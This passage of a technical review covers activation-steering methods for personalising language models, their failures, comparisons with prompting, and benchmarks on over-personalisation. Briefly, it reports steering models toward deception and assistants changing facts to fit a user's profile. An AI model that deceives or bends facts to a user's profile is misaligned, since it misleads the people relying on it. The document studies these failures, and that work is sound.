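1. Take an article from her history and have a general model, such as GPT-3.5, write a neutral headline for it.
2. Run the model that will be steered on the article followed by her headline, then on the article followed by the neutral one. Record the activations at the last token, at one layer.
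3. Subtract the neutral activations from hers, repeat for all her past articles, and average the differences.

As a formula, with *x*ᵢ for the article, *y*ᵢ for her headline, *ŷ*ᵢ for the neutral one and *h* for the activations, the vector is

*s* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*h*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *h*(*x*ᵢ, *ŷ*ᵢ)].

Both headlines are about the same article, so most of the subject matter should cancel out. The software then adds α × *s* at the same layer for every token the model writes, where α is the steering strength.

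One author in the tests favoured headlines such as "The Anxiety of Hiring a Nanny: Tips for the Screening Process". Given her article about teenagers' safety online, Llama 2 without steering produced "Set boundaries and rules for internet use". With her vector, it produced "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents", which has a colon and the word "tips", like her nanny headline.

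Zhang and colleagues tested StyleVector on six writing tasks from LaMP and its counterpart for longer texts. On METEOR, which scores word overlap with the author's real text from 0 to 1, StyleVector improved on the unpersonalised model by 0.8% for paper abstracts, 2.5% for headlines and 17.5% for tweets, and by about 8% on average across all six tasks. It also beat retrieval and private adapters on every task, though its lead over the better retrieval method for headlines was only 0.0809 to 0.0807.

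The reductions in storage and time are clearer than the gains in quality. A vector takes up 0.01 MB, compared with 17 MB for an adapter. Preparation took 12 to 27 seconds per user, about a fifth of the time it took to train an adapter. Steering also produced answers faster than an adapter, which the software first had to load and merge into the model. Retrieval was faster than steering for reviews and scholarly titles, but slower for headlines and abstracts, where authors had longer histories. The paper's estimate of the computation, two passes through the model for each past text, excludes writing the neutral versions.

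A more serious doubt is that the vector may not capture what is particular to the user. It contrasts the user with GPT-3.5, so it includes anything that distinguishes people from GPT-3.5, and it could raise the scores simply by making Llama 2 sound less like a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues show that probes can separate authors' real texts from neutral ones very accurately, but this doesn't show that the vectors separate one author from another. Some evidence suggests that they do. When the researchers grouped similar vectors, authors in one group often began headlines with a number and ended them with a note such as "(PHOTOS)", while those in another used dashes. A better test would be to steer one author's texts with another's vector, as in the shuffled-user control, but the paper doesn't report one.

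### SteerX

StyleVector treats all of a user's text as evidence of her style, including phrases that anyone would have written. SteerX, the method from Zhao and colleagues, tries to separate the two. It gives each token in a past text a score:

score = ln P(token | her other texts) − ln P(token | no other texts).

Suppose a user's film review includes the phrase "a real gem". When the model reaches "gem" without the user's other reviews in the prompt, it gives the word a probability of 0.03. Adding those reviews raises the probability to 0.12, so the word's score is ln(0.12/0.03), or 1.39. The word "the" goes from 0.60 to 0.62 and scores 0.03. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold for reviews at 1, which means a token has to become at least 2.7 times as probable. SteerX therefore keeps "gem" and drops "the".

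High-scoring words can reflect her subjects as well as her style. If she mostly reviews films about dogs, her other reviews will also make "dog" more probable.

A language model then turns the surviving tokens into a description, such as a note that her reviews balance general impressions with specific details. SteerX uses this description to improve existing methods. With StyleVector, it combines the usual activation difference with the difference between the activations for the description and for the neutral text. With Context Steering, it measures how the description changes the logits.

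The tests used film reviews and Reddit posts by the 100 most active users in each dataset, and two sizes of Qwen3. The prompt included the two past texts most relevant to each request, and the steered versions kept them there. These are the METEOR scores:

| | Reviews, 8B model | Reviews, 14B model | Posts, 8B model | Posts, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two past texts in the prompt | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.191 | 0.222 |
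| With StyleVector | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.190 | 0.215 |
| With StyleVector and SteerX | 0.214 | 0.219 | 0.194 | 0.215 |
| With Context Steering | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.209 | 0.224 |
| With Context Steering and SteerX | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.209 | 0.233 |

SteerX changed StyleVector's scores by −0.4% to 2.3% and Context Steering's by 0.1% to 4.1%. For posts with the larger model, StyleVector, with or without SteerX, did worse than the prompt alone.

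The paper's summary figures for SteerX are much larger, with gains of up to 57.8% over a model that knows nothing about the user. Each figure averages four measures, and one measure accounts for most of the gain. For reviews with the smaller model, the average gain is 28.9%, but BLEU, which counts matching runs of words, rose by 85% from a very low base, while the other three measures rose by 4% to 17%.

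### FleetPilot

A person may write formally to clients and casually to friends, and a single average can lose both styles. Suppose one number in the activations tracks formality, and her work emails give differences of 2 while her messages to friends give −2. If she has equal numbers of each, the average is 0 and the vector does nothing for formality. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet Pilot*, keep the differences separate and pick the relevant ones for each request:

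1. Take a past request and the answer the user gave. Put related items from her history in front of them, and run the model over the whole text.
2. Do the same with items from other users' histories in front. The request and the answer stay exactly the same.
3. Average the activations over the answer's tokens in each version, and subtract the second average from the first. Store the result along with the text it came from.
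4. When a new request arrives, find the stored texts most similar to it, average their vectors and add the result while the model writes.

For each text, FleetPilot stores one vector from just after the attention heads and another from the feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately.

Contrasting a user's history with other people's should remove from the vector what all human writers have in common, which StyleVector's contrast with GPT-3.5 doesn't do. But Du and colleagues concede that the two sets of items may also differ in topic, length and facts, and that these differences can end up in the vectors.

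They tested FleetPilot on the records of 200 users per dataset. The tasks were writing headlines, writing abstracts, and choosing the right web function for a request, such as a search. All the methods in the table except the first had past examples in the prompt:

| | Headlines (METEOR) | Abstracts (METEOR) | Web functions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.100 | 0.200 | 60.2% |
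| Three past examples | 0.126 | 0.244 | 84.2% |
| A private adapter (OPPU) | 0.135 | 0.258 | 83.9% |
| StyleVector | 0.135 | 0.255 | 81.4% |
| FleetPilot | 0.147 | 0.261 | 85.7% |

FleetPilot scored highest on all three tasks, but most of its gain over a model given no data about the user came from the examples in the prompt. With ten examples instead of three, prompting reached 0.256 for abstracts, only 0.005 below steering. The second vector doesn't always help, since accuracy on web functions was slightly higher with only the attention vector (85.9%) than with both.

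Du and colleagues claim "extreme superiority" for FleetPilot when there is little data, but in their test with about six past items per user, it scored best on only one of three measures of abstract writing. PersonaVector, another steering method, was ahead on the second, and a personalised reward model on the third. FleetPilot's METEOR score fell only from 0.261 with the full history to 0.254 with six items, which is encouraging for new users. But the other methods' scores also fell very little, so this task may depend more on seeing a few examples of abstracts than on knowing the author.

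FleetPilot needs less than 1 MB per user and made generation 6% to 16% slower. A new preference can take effect as soon as the software has made a vector for it, with no retraining. In tests on three later periods of headline writing, FleetPilot scored best on eight of nine measures. However, it picks vectors by text similarity, regardless of their date. A user who has given up meat could still get steakhouse recommendations unless the software deletes her old vectors.

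### VISTA

The methods described so far start from text a person has written. VISTA, from Xu and colleagues, instead starts from a person's answers to a survey about her values, and uses other people's answers to work out what hers imply.

A small encoder turns the statements she agreed with into 32 numbers and estimates how uncertain each one is. A hypernetwork turns those numbers into a steering vector, which the software adds at layer 10 of Llama 3 8B. Every user's vector has the same length, so only its direction varies. Xu and colleagues trained the hypernetwork by steering the model on survey questions and adjusting the vector until the model picked the respondent's actual answers. No one had to define poles or write contrasting texts, but the training required data from thousands of people.

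**Choosing an answer.** The largest test used the World Values Survey, which asks about topics such as religion, immigration and science. The researchers trained on 3,956 people from the US and UK and tested on 848 others. VISTA was 2.6 percentage points more accurate at predicting each person's remaining answers than a prompt that listed all their known answers. On questions where opinion was more evenly divided, the lead was only 0.3 points, effectively a tie. VISTA also tied with prompting on PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans, and beat it by nearly ten points in a test with simulated diners.

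Before steering, Xu and colleagues checked whether the 32 numbers describe the individual by having a small model predict people's answers directly from them. Using the right person's numbers instead of a stranger's raised accuracy by 11.4 points for the simulated diners, 8.7 for the World Values Survey and 2.0 for PrimeX. When the language model was given the right person's profile instead of a stranger's, the gain from steering was about five times the gain from prompting for the diners, twice for PrimeX and about equal for the World Values Survey. In the trial runs used to choose the layer, a person's own vector beat a stranger's by up to 5.1 points. Knowing the individual therefore helps, but much less for the real people than for the simulated diners.

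Steering also made some correct answers wrong. When PrimeX respondents held the majority view, accuracy fell by 3.7 points, because VISTA sometimes wrongly inferred that they would disagree with most people.

For open-ended answers, VISTA's hypernetwork produces a soft prefix instead of a steering vector. The prefix is a set of 16 vectors that the model processes as if they were tokens at the start of the prompt. With these prefixes, the model wrote opinions for 686 PrimeX respondents, and an LLM judge decided which side each text took. VISTA's texts matched the respondents' own answers 2.7 to 4.3 points more often than texts from the unsteered model or from prompts that described the person.

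Less than half of that lead came from knowing the person. When Xu and colleagues replaced each respondent's prefix with one for the average respondent, the score fell by only 1.2 points. The rest of the lead probably came from training on explanations written by people, which taught the model to take a side. The prompted versions recited the person's beliefs about the world in 77.6% of texts, compared with 0.9% for VISTA. The judge gave no verdict on 47% of real respondents' explanations, and was right about 95.4% of the others.

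VISTA can also select which survey questions to use, and it stops when the best remaining question would add little. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after about 8 of 131 questions and kept 93.5% of the gain from a full set of answers. On PrimeX, it used about a quarter of the available questions and kept 62.5% of the gain. Both results are for tasks where the model chooses an answer, and nobody has shown which questions would help most with free text.

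The main direction that VISTA found in the World Values Survey runs from secular to traditional religious views. A person's position along it might help predict their opinion on immigration, but probably not whether they like a quiet table at dinner.

### The assistant trained on 1,000 personas

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that offers help without being asked and has to learn when a particular user will welcome it. They sort preferences into five categories: timing, which tasks matter most, how much the assistant may do by itself, communication style, and how behaviour should change with the setting.

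In the first stage, the model learns what people in general want. The researchers took 1,000 fictional adults from a collection based on US census statistics, and GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each. Simulated users then reacted to offers of help during the week. The researchers used the resulting examples, about 100,000 in all, to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to recognise the relevant categories and respond suitably. Five people rated 600 of the examples, and 67.4% of their ratings were "usable" and 24.9% "borderline".

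The second stage adapts the model to one user and can run on her phone without changing the weights. Each category has its own vector, which is the difference between the model's mean activations for what she asked for and for what she rejected.

If the assistant gives her a long recipe while she is cooking and she replies, "Just tell me the next step," the recipe counts as the rejected text and her reply as the preferred one. The software updates the two averages and adds all five vectors while the model writes, each multiplied by its own strength. But the recipe and her reply differ in more than length, and the vector may also encode the difference between an assistant's answer and a user's complaint.

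Strengths rise, up to a fixed limit, when she rejects or ignores an offer or gives a low rating. They decay when no recent feedback supports the preference. The paper doesn't give the amounts, so suppose that each complaint adds 0.5 and each interaction without supporting feedback reduces the strength by 10%. Two complaints about long answers bring the strength to 1. After ten interactions without a complaint, it has fallen to 0.35 and the answers may be getting longer again. Decay makes sense if she has changed her mind, but she may have stopped complaining because the answers were short enough. The system needs to count her satisfaction as support.

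In simulations with 1,000 personas, the share of moments when the assistant correctly chose to speak or stay silent was:

- 14% for the untrained model;
- 39% after training on responses alone;
- 82% after training that included the five categories;
- about 87% with personal steering vectors as well;
- 90% when the researchers trained the weights on each user's choices instead of steering.

Most of the improvement therefore came from the first stage, before the assistant had any information about the individual. The untrained model is also a strange baseline, because if each decision was a yes or no, the opposite of its choice would have been right 86% of the time.

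Xuan and colleagues also ran a study with 34 people, who more often preferred the personalised responses and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as the assistant adapted. The participants judged illustrated stories about everyday situations on a website, and someone who approves of an interruption in a story may feel differently when she is interrupted while cooking.

### Choosing among them

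Only the 1,000-personas study asked people what they thought of the results. The others used real people's records, which is better than inventing users, but they measured whether the model reproduced an old text or answer.

| | Data from the user | Stored for each user | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleVector | Past texts; averages of 18 to 287 per person in the tests | One vector, 0.01 MB | Overlap with real authors' texts |
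| SteerX | Two relevant past texts for each request | The past texts | Overlap with texts by the 100 most active users |
| FleetPilot | Past requests and answers, perhaps as few as six | Under 1 MB of vectors | Overlap with real texts, and accuracy on web functions |
| VISTA | Survey answers, perhaps as few as eight | 32 numbers or one vector | Real survey answers, simulated diners and an LLM judge |
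| 1,000-personas assistant | Reactions to its offers | Vectors and strengths for five categories | 1,000 simulated users, and 34 people judging stories |

With no history from the user, a developer has to rely on what other people want. Training on a population gives the assistant reasonable defaults, and a few well-chosen questions can then help find where the user fits within that population. With half a dozen texts, it makes sense to start by putting them all in the prompt, and FleetPilot is worth trying if that isn't enough. StyleVector becomes more attractive with dozens of texts, because its average is less noisy and the prompt would otherwise get long. If the texts come from very different situations, FleetPilot's separate vectors are safer than one average.

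A method may be wrong for some kinds of preference, however much data there is. StyleVector, SteerX and FleetPilot mostly learn how a person writes, so they suit an assistant that drafts her emails better than one that answers her questions. VISTA suits opinions that follow from broader values. Learning when to interrupt her requires data on her reactions, because old emails won't show when she wants to be left alone. A taste for quiet restaurants is easy to name and common to many people, so a sentence in the prompt or a shared vector is enough.

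For a developer on a small budget, StyleVector needs the least storage and adds almost no computation to each answer. SteerX is harder to justify because it scores the user's past texts token by token and writes descriptions of them, for gains of a few percent at most. VISTA needs little computation for each new user, but the whole project took about 1,800 GPU hours, including failed runs. A developer who switches to a new language model can keep VISTA's encoder and its method of choosing questions, but has to retrain the hypernetwork.

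## Where steering fails, and how it compares with prompting

A steering vector may have no visible effect, work in one task but not another, interfere with another vector, or push answers the wrong way. These failures show up differently in the text, and some are easy to miss. The broadest evidence comes from Subbiah and colleagues, who tested their 36 writing-style vectors on two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

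### Traits that don't steer

Steering worked much better for some traits than for others, even with the best layer and strength the researchers found for each. On both models, the ten most effective vectors included those for bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. The ten least effective included those for rhyme, screenplay form, tweet style, question-and-answer structure, conditional expressions and third-person narration.

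When steering failed, Qwen more often wrote incoherent text, while Llama more often wrote a normal answer with little sign of the trait. Llama's failures are harder to spot because they would pass a check for coherence. Some vectors worked well on only one model, such as the emoji vector on Qwen and the onomatopoeia vector on Llama, so a developer who changes models can't assume that steering will still work for the same preferences.

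Subbiah and colleagues think steering works best for traits that shape a whole answer and resemble what models already tend to write, and worst for unusual devices that matter only in certain places. Rhyme, for example, matters most at the end of a line, but the software adds the same vector at every token. This explanation fits rhyme and formal tone well, but not every trait. Steering worked well for capitals used for emphasis, which affect only a few words, and badly for third-person narration, which runs through a whole text.

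Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and found that steering was no more effective when the positive and negative examples had very different activations (the correlation was −0.05). A developer therefore has to generate text to find out whether a vector works. Raising the strength doesn't reliably fix a weak trait either. As strength rose, most traits became clearer, peaked and then faded, while the answers became steadily less coherent and relevant. Collecting more examples helped in a test with a vegan persona, where vectors made from larger sets still worked at higher strengths.

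### Traits that vanish in a different task

Subbiah and colleagues made and tuned their vectors with short general questions, such as how to get better at public speaking, then tested them on emails and summaries from PLUME, the writing benchmark. Many traits that had been clear in answers to the questions scored much lower in PLUME. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly on both models, and more traits weakened in summaries than in emails. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a strong style is less natural in summaries because they are usually impersonal. Tweet style, however, became much clearer in PLUME, perhaps because summaries are already short.

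Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because the two tests used different judges and scales. But a user could still notice if her assistant is playful when she asks about coffee and flat when it summarises a report. Tuning each vector on the tasks users ask for help with should reduce the difference.

The same weakness affects software that reads traits from activations instead of steering the model. Subbiah and colleagues warn that a direction found with one kind of text may be unreliable for monitoring another kind.

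### Two preferences at once

The woman in the restaurant example wants dinner to be both cheap and quiet, and the vectors for these preferences may work against each other. Suppose the first number in the activations tracks price, the second tracks quiet, and the vector for cheap is (−4, 0). If most of the developer's examples of quiet restaurants were expensive, the vector for quiet might be (3, 4). Adding the two gives (−1, 4), so the quiet vector cancels three quarters of the push towards cheap places. Her assistant would recommend quiet restaurants with little regard for price.

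Subbiah and colleagues compare four ways of combining vectors. In the formulas below, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the vectors, α₁ and α₂ are the strengths that worked best for each vector alone, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the same vectors rescaled to a length of 1. The examples use strengths of 1.

- **Orthogonalised:** α₁*v*₁ + α₂(*v*₂ − (*v*₂ · *u*₁)*u*₁). This removes from the second vector whatever lies along the first. The quiet vector becomes (0, 4), and the total is (−4, 4).
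- **Different layers:** the software adds α₁*v*₁ at the layer that suited the first vector and α₂*v*₂ at the layer that suited the second. If both worked best at the same layer, the second moves down by one.
- **Tuned mean:** (α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂) / 2. The total is (−0.5, 2).
- **Unit norm:** α × (*u*₁ + *u*₂) / 2, with one shared strength α. The researchers set α at about twice the average length of the vectors, which is 9 here, so the total is (−1.8, 3.6).

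Orthogonalising and the tuned mean need both vectors to be at the same layer. When the vectors are at different layers, the paper uses the different-layers method instead, so the results for these three methods partly overlap.

Here are the scores from steering for two traits at once, on the same kind of question the researchers used to make the vectors. The numbers in brackets show the change from steering for one trait at a time.

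| Method | Qwen: expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 (−28.5) | 36.8 | 56.5 (−15.7) | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 (−26.6) | 40.5 | 53.0 (−18.9) | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 (−29.9) | 47.9 | 52.3 (−19.9) | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 (−40.1) | 97.0 | 46.2 (−25.7) | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 (−20.1) | 75.9 | 49.2 (−22.7) | 87.6 |

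Only the unit-norm methods stayed above the paper's coherence threshold of 75. At layer 20, unit norm was the most expressive method for Qwen, though its average expression score was 63.0 for one trait and 49.7 for the other. For Llama, orthogonalising was the most expressive, but much of the text it produced was incoherent. Several of the differences in expression are small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in coherence are much larger.

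The researchers then steered for up to four traits at once on PLUME's emails and summaries. With four traits, most methods scored zero or below on the benchmark's scale from −2 to 2, so on average the text showed no sign of the preferences or went against them. Text steered with unit norm stayed coherent and became more so as the number of traits increased.

The formula divides a fixed α equally among the traits, so each of two traits gets a push of α/2 and each of four gets only α/4. The model writes better with four traits because the software steers it half as hard towards each preference. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising α as the number of traits grows, which means tuning it again each time. The test also combined two problems, because the vectors had to work together and in a new task.

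### Why two preferences worked in *Steerable Chatbots*

Bo and colleagues got more hopeful results when they steered for cuisine (Asian to American) and age (children to adults) at the same time, varying both strengths. The effects were roughly additive, meaning each strength moved the answers along its own scale by about the same amount, whatever the other strength was. The range shrank slightly when both strengths were large.

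The two results conflict less than they seem. Bo and colleagues chose cuisine and age because those vectors overlapped the least of their five. The vectors for cheap and quiet could overlap much more. Cuisine and age also concern what the model recommends, and one suggestion can satisfy both, such as an adults' bar that serves sake and small Japanese dishes. Styles have to be combined in the same sentences, which can be hard, as in a rhyming screenplay written in modern slang.

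The two studies also measured success differently. Bo and colleagues scored similarity to Yelp reviews, so even a slight shift in the right direction counted as an effect. Subbiah and colleagues required traits to be clearly expressed and compared the results with the best result for each trait alone. Bo and colleagues also steered for at most two preferences at once, and in their other experiments they steered for only one at a time to keep the model stable.

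Scoring answers by their similarity to reviews can hide serious mistakes. When Bo and colleagues steered Mistral 7B towards American food and adults, it recommended The Slanted Door, a Vietnamese restaurant in San Francisco, for its "contemporary American dishes". Small models make mistakes like this without steering, so the vectors may not have caused this one, but the wrong description would still improve the score for American food.

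### A dislike that comes back as a like

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tests whether a vector can carry a preference from one conversation to the next. In the first conversation, the user says, "I can't stand jazz music." The software records the model's activations as it reads ordinary follow-up messages, such as a request for new music, and stores how they differ from those of a reference version. In a later conversation on a similar subject, it adds this difference to the model's activations.

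The result depended on the reference. Jumle scored replies from −1 (against the user's taste) to 1 (in line with it), using Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters:

| What the software subtracted | Change, 2B model | Change, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite statement ("I'm a huge jazz fan.") | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| The average of similar statements ("I can't stand rock music.") | −0.38 | −0.37 |
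| The follow-up message alone | −0.25 | −0.31 |

Only the first version steered replies away from what the user disliked. With the second, the larger model recommended Miles Davis and Bill Evans when the user who hated jazz asked for music to cook to.

Subtracting the opposite statement cancels the shared subject, jazz, and leaves the attitude, whereas subtracting statements about rock and pop cancels "I can't stand" and leaves jazz. The mention of jazz also dominates when the software subtracts only the follow-up, which Jumle thinks is because language models represent negation weakly. The test also included the dislike "I don't drink alcohol", for which this mistake would be much worse than for music.

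The test covered only eight dislikes, and language models did all the scoring, but the reversal also appeared with two judges from other model families. StyleVector and FleetPilot don't subtract an opposite either. They mostly deal with writing style, but a developer who adapts them to dislikes should check which way the vector steers the answers.

### AxBench

An early large comparison with prompting went badly for steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used 500 concepts and tried to get Gemma 2 models to work each one into their answers to ordinary instructions. The paper's example of a concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. For the prompting method, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

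score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall. One with a 0 for any of the three gets 0, so a vivid mention of the bridge can't make up for ignoring the question. These are the averages for some of the methods:

| Method | 2B model | 9B model | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
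| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect a concept and to make suitable answers more likely. It nearly matched prompting on the smaller model at one of the two layers tested. On the larger model, prompting improved a great deal but steering didn't. Probes, which Bo and colleagues used for their vectors, were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. With every method, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well.

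AxBench only loosely resembles the task of matching personal preferences. Many of its concepts are specific words or subjects, whereas steering seems better suited to broad qualities such as formality. Also, a user who likes quiet restaurants doesn't want her assistant to mention quietness in every answer.

Sparse autoencoders are networks that split a model's activations into many separate features, each with its own direction. They scored only 0.165 in AxBench, but *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that their features come close to LoRA on the same benchmark when a supervised procedure selects and labels them. That is a big improvement, though LoRA itself scored well below prompting.

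### Comparisons on traits and preferences

Bas and Novak compared steering with a prompt that simply told the model who to be. Llama 3.1 8B got these average scores for trait expression, out of 100:

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
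| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can bring out a disposition the model already has but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. However, their test of different steering strengths suggests the opposite, because personas reached higher peaks than personality traits. Steered answers were also much less relevant and coherent than prompted ones, averaging 44.0 for relevance compared with about 80, and 49.3 for coherence compared with about 88. The steering averages may include strengths that no developer would choose.

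Jumle's study is closer to personalisation, because it compares storing a preference as a vector with writing it in the prompt. For 15 broad leanings, such as a tight budget or a liking for quiet, the vector improved the score by 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.11 on the larger one. Writing the preference in the prompt improved it by 0.72 and 0.81. When the vector's strength was doubled, the main judge rated 61% and 41% of replies incoherent, though other judges were more lenient and found a clearer benefit.

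The vectors worked well for people who prefer quiet, get up early or don't eat meat. They had no effect for people with coeliac disease, lactose intolerance or young children. A developer who stored a user's medical diet as a vector could therefore put that user at risk.

Steering did even worse when a reply needed a fact about the user, such as her dog's name. The models used the fact properly at most 15% of the time with a stored vector and at least 96% with a prompt. At a steering strength of 2, a typical answer to a question about the dog began "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". Jumle's explanation is that a model rereads the prompt for each new question and uses whatever is relevant, while a stored vector is a fixed average that keeps only what is useful for every question. A vector therefore works better for a liking for quiet, which affects most restaurant questions in the same way, than for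 a dog's name, which belongs in one particular place in a sentence.

A developer can combine steering with prompting. FleetPilot, from Du and colleagues, did better with both than with examples in the prompt alone. On the task of choosing web functions, accuracy with prompting alone fell from 84.2% with three examples to 79.7% with ten, so adding examples didn't always help. But StyleVector did worse on that task than a prompt with three examples, so adding a vector can worsen the results of a good prompt.

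### Degree and persistence

None of these comparisons tests whether steering gives fine control of degree, which is one of the main arguments for it. AxBench uses whichever strength scores best, and Bas and Novak measure how strongly a trait comes through. Neither tests whether a model can deliver a moderate amount of a trait on request. Bo and colleagues found that, within the functional range, the effect rose almost linearly with strength once they accounted for perplexity. If that held exactly, a strength of 20 would move answers twice as far as a strength of 10. A fair test would compare three steering strengths with prompts for "slightly", "fairly" and "very" quiet restaurants, and have people rank the answers.

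Supporters of steering also argue that it lasts. Subbiah and colleagues point out that language models can lose track of instructions in long conversations, whereas software can add a steering vector at every token, however long the conversation. Xuan and colleagues' assistant uses vectors to keep a user's preferences between sessions without a written memory. But the same vector may not have the same effect on the fiftieth message as on the first. There seems to be no direct comparison of steering and prompting over long conversations, and the conversations in Bo and colleagues' study averaged only about five or six turns.

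Forgetting is also easy to fix with prompting, because the software can repeat the preference just before each new message. This adds only a few tokens for "I like quiet restaurants" but many more for a long history, where a vector has an advantage.

A vector that is always on can affect replies where the preference is irrelevant. For example, a preference for quiet restaurants shouldn't change an email to the bank. Jumle's software adds the vector only when the conversation resembles the one in which the vector was stored. With this restriction, about 98% of replies to unrelated prompts were identical to those without the vector, compared with 6% to 10% when it was always on.

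A sentence in the prompt can also include a reason or an exception, such as "somewhere quiet, unless it's a birthday". A vector for quiet can't represent the birthday exception. For a preference like this, a developer should have good evidence from her own tests before she replaces the sentence with a vector.

### Access and model size

Because steering needs access to a model's activations, Bo and colleagues couldn't use larger or closed models. A company that runs a closed model could offer steering itself, for example as a set of tested sliders. It would have to remake the vectors for each new model but wouldn't have to let customers upload their own. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic study that used steering to try to reduce social bias and also found that strong steering harmed the model's abilities.

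The main studies of steering failures and the comparisons with prompting used models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters. Researchers have trained steering vectors for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but that doesn't show whether steering would beat a prompt on a model that large. In both AxBench and Jumle's study, the gap between prompting and steering was wider on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the 2-billion one, perhaps because larger models follow written instructions better. But each study compared only two sizes from one model family, which is weak evidence, and Subbiah and colleagues say they can't tell whether the limits they found apply to much larger models. Their code and test sets are public, so a laboratory with enough computing power could test the same 36 traits on a large open model.

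## Keeping personalisation from misleading, flattering or exposing the user

An assistant can infer a user's preferences correctly, apply them reliably and still harm her. It may apply a preference where it is irrelevant, change the facts it gives her based on her profile, encourage her to become attached to it, or reveal something private. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others, so a developer has to test for each.

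### Preferences in the wrong place

Over-personalisation means using what is known about a user where it doesn't apply. Suppose the woman who likes quiet restaurants asks where to take her nephew for his eighteenth birthday. If her assistant picks a quiet bistro, it has applied her taste to a party meant for him.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, attribute the problem to memory software that tends to return stored notes about the user even when none of them is relevant, and to models that then give those notes too much weight. In their tests, the models gave more than twice as much attention to the notes as to the question, after adjustment for length.

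Their benchmark has 1,700 questions based on long conversations by 20 people. Some questions are far from anything the user talks about, such as a cooking enthusiast's question about internet protocols. Others look related to her interests but aren't. These are the scores for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, where 100 is best and "variety" measures how much the answers to related questions differ from one another:

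| | Unrelated questions | Questions that only look related | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 |
| MemU, a more elaborate memory system | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 |

A model without memory scores almost perfectly because it has nothing personal to mention, so the comparison between the two memory systems is more informative. The more elaborate system did worse. The variety score also penalises some good answers, since a vegetarian who asks about five dinners should get five meatless ones.

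*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models by putting 4 to 16 notes about a user in the prompt. On 200 questions where some notes came from an unrelated part of the user's life, the median failure rate was 53%. GPT-5.2 failed on 4% and one version of Qwen3 on 91%. Everyday rates are probably much lower, because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if any of three answers was bad. If the three answers were independent and equally risky, a failure rate of 22% per answer would produce the 53%.

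When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped the notes between questions, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Models therefore seem most likely to misuse a note that shares a theme with the question, as in the example of the nephew's birthday. Models failed on 45% of the questions where they could mistakenly apply the user's traits to somebody else.

A developer can detect misplaced use of a preference by asking each question with and without the user's notes and checking whether the recommendation changes when it shouldn't. This comparison matters even more for steering, because a steered answer needn't contain a giveaway such as "since you like quiet places". The test should also include questions where the preference does matter. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) has models choose between ignoring a preference, letting it support the answer and letting it dominate,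 which is closer to the decision an assistant faces than a yes-or-no choice about whether to use the preference.

The remedies tried so far involve a trade-off between preventing misuse of notes and using the relevant ones. Hu and colleagues tried prompts that remind the model to check whether a note is relevant, and methods that condense the notes. The most effective of these improved scores on their benchmark by up to 20%, but lowered performance on a test of useful memory by up to 8.5%. In *PersistBench*, using a separate model to filter the notes cut misplaced use from 50% to 31%, but failures to use relevant notes rose from 19% to 27%. A prompt refined by automatic search gave a better balance. It told the model to sort notes into directly relevant, relevant as background and irrelevant, and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts.

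### Facts that change with the profile

Cooking a wine sauce usually leaves some of the alcohol in it. An assistant might mention this to a wine lover as a cooking tip and tell someone who avoids alcohol to ask the kitchen before ordering. Both answers are fine, but the assistant shouldn't tell either person that the alcohol is all gone.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Personalization Misleads* that a user's history shifts the model's activations in ways that overlap with the directions the model uses for facts. In their tests, the history changed the activations more when it led to a wrong answer than when the answer stayed right, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

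They propose a remedy that uses activation steering:

1. Run the model with and without the user's history, and find the layer where the history most affects the probability of the right answer.
2. Train a probe at that layer to estimate *p*, the probability that the history is distorting a fact.
3. If *p* is above a threshold, subtract the shift that the history caused. Otherwise, add a vector that points from history-based answers towards factual ones, multiplied by γ × (*p* − 0.5), where γ sets the strength.

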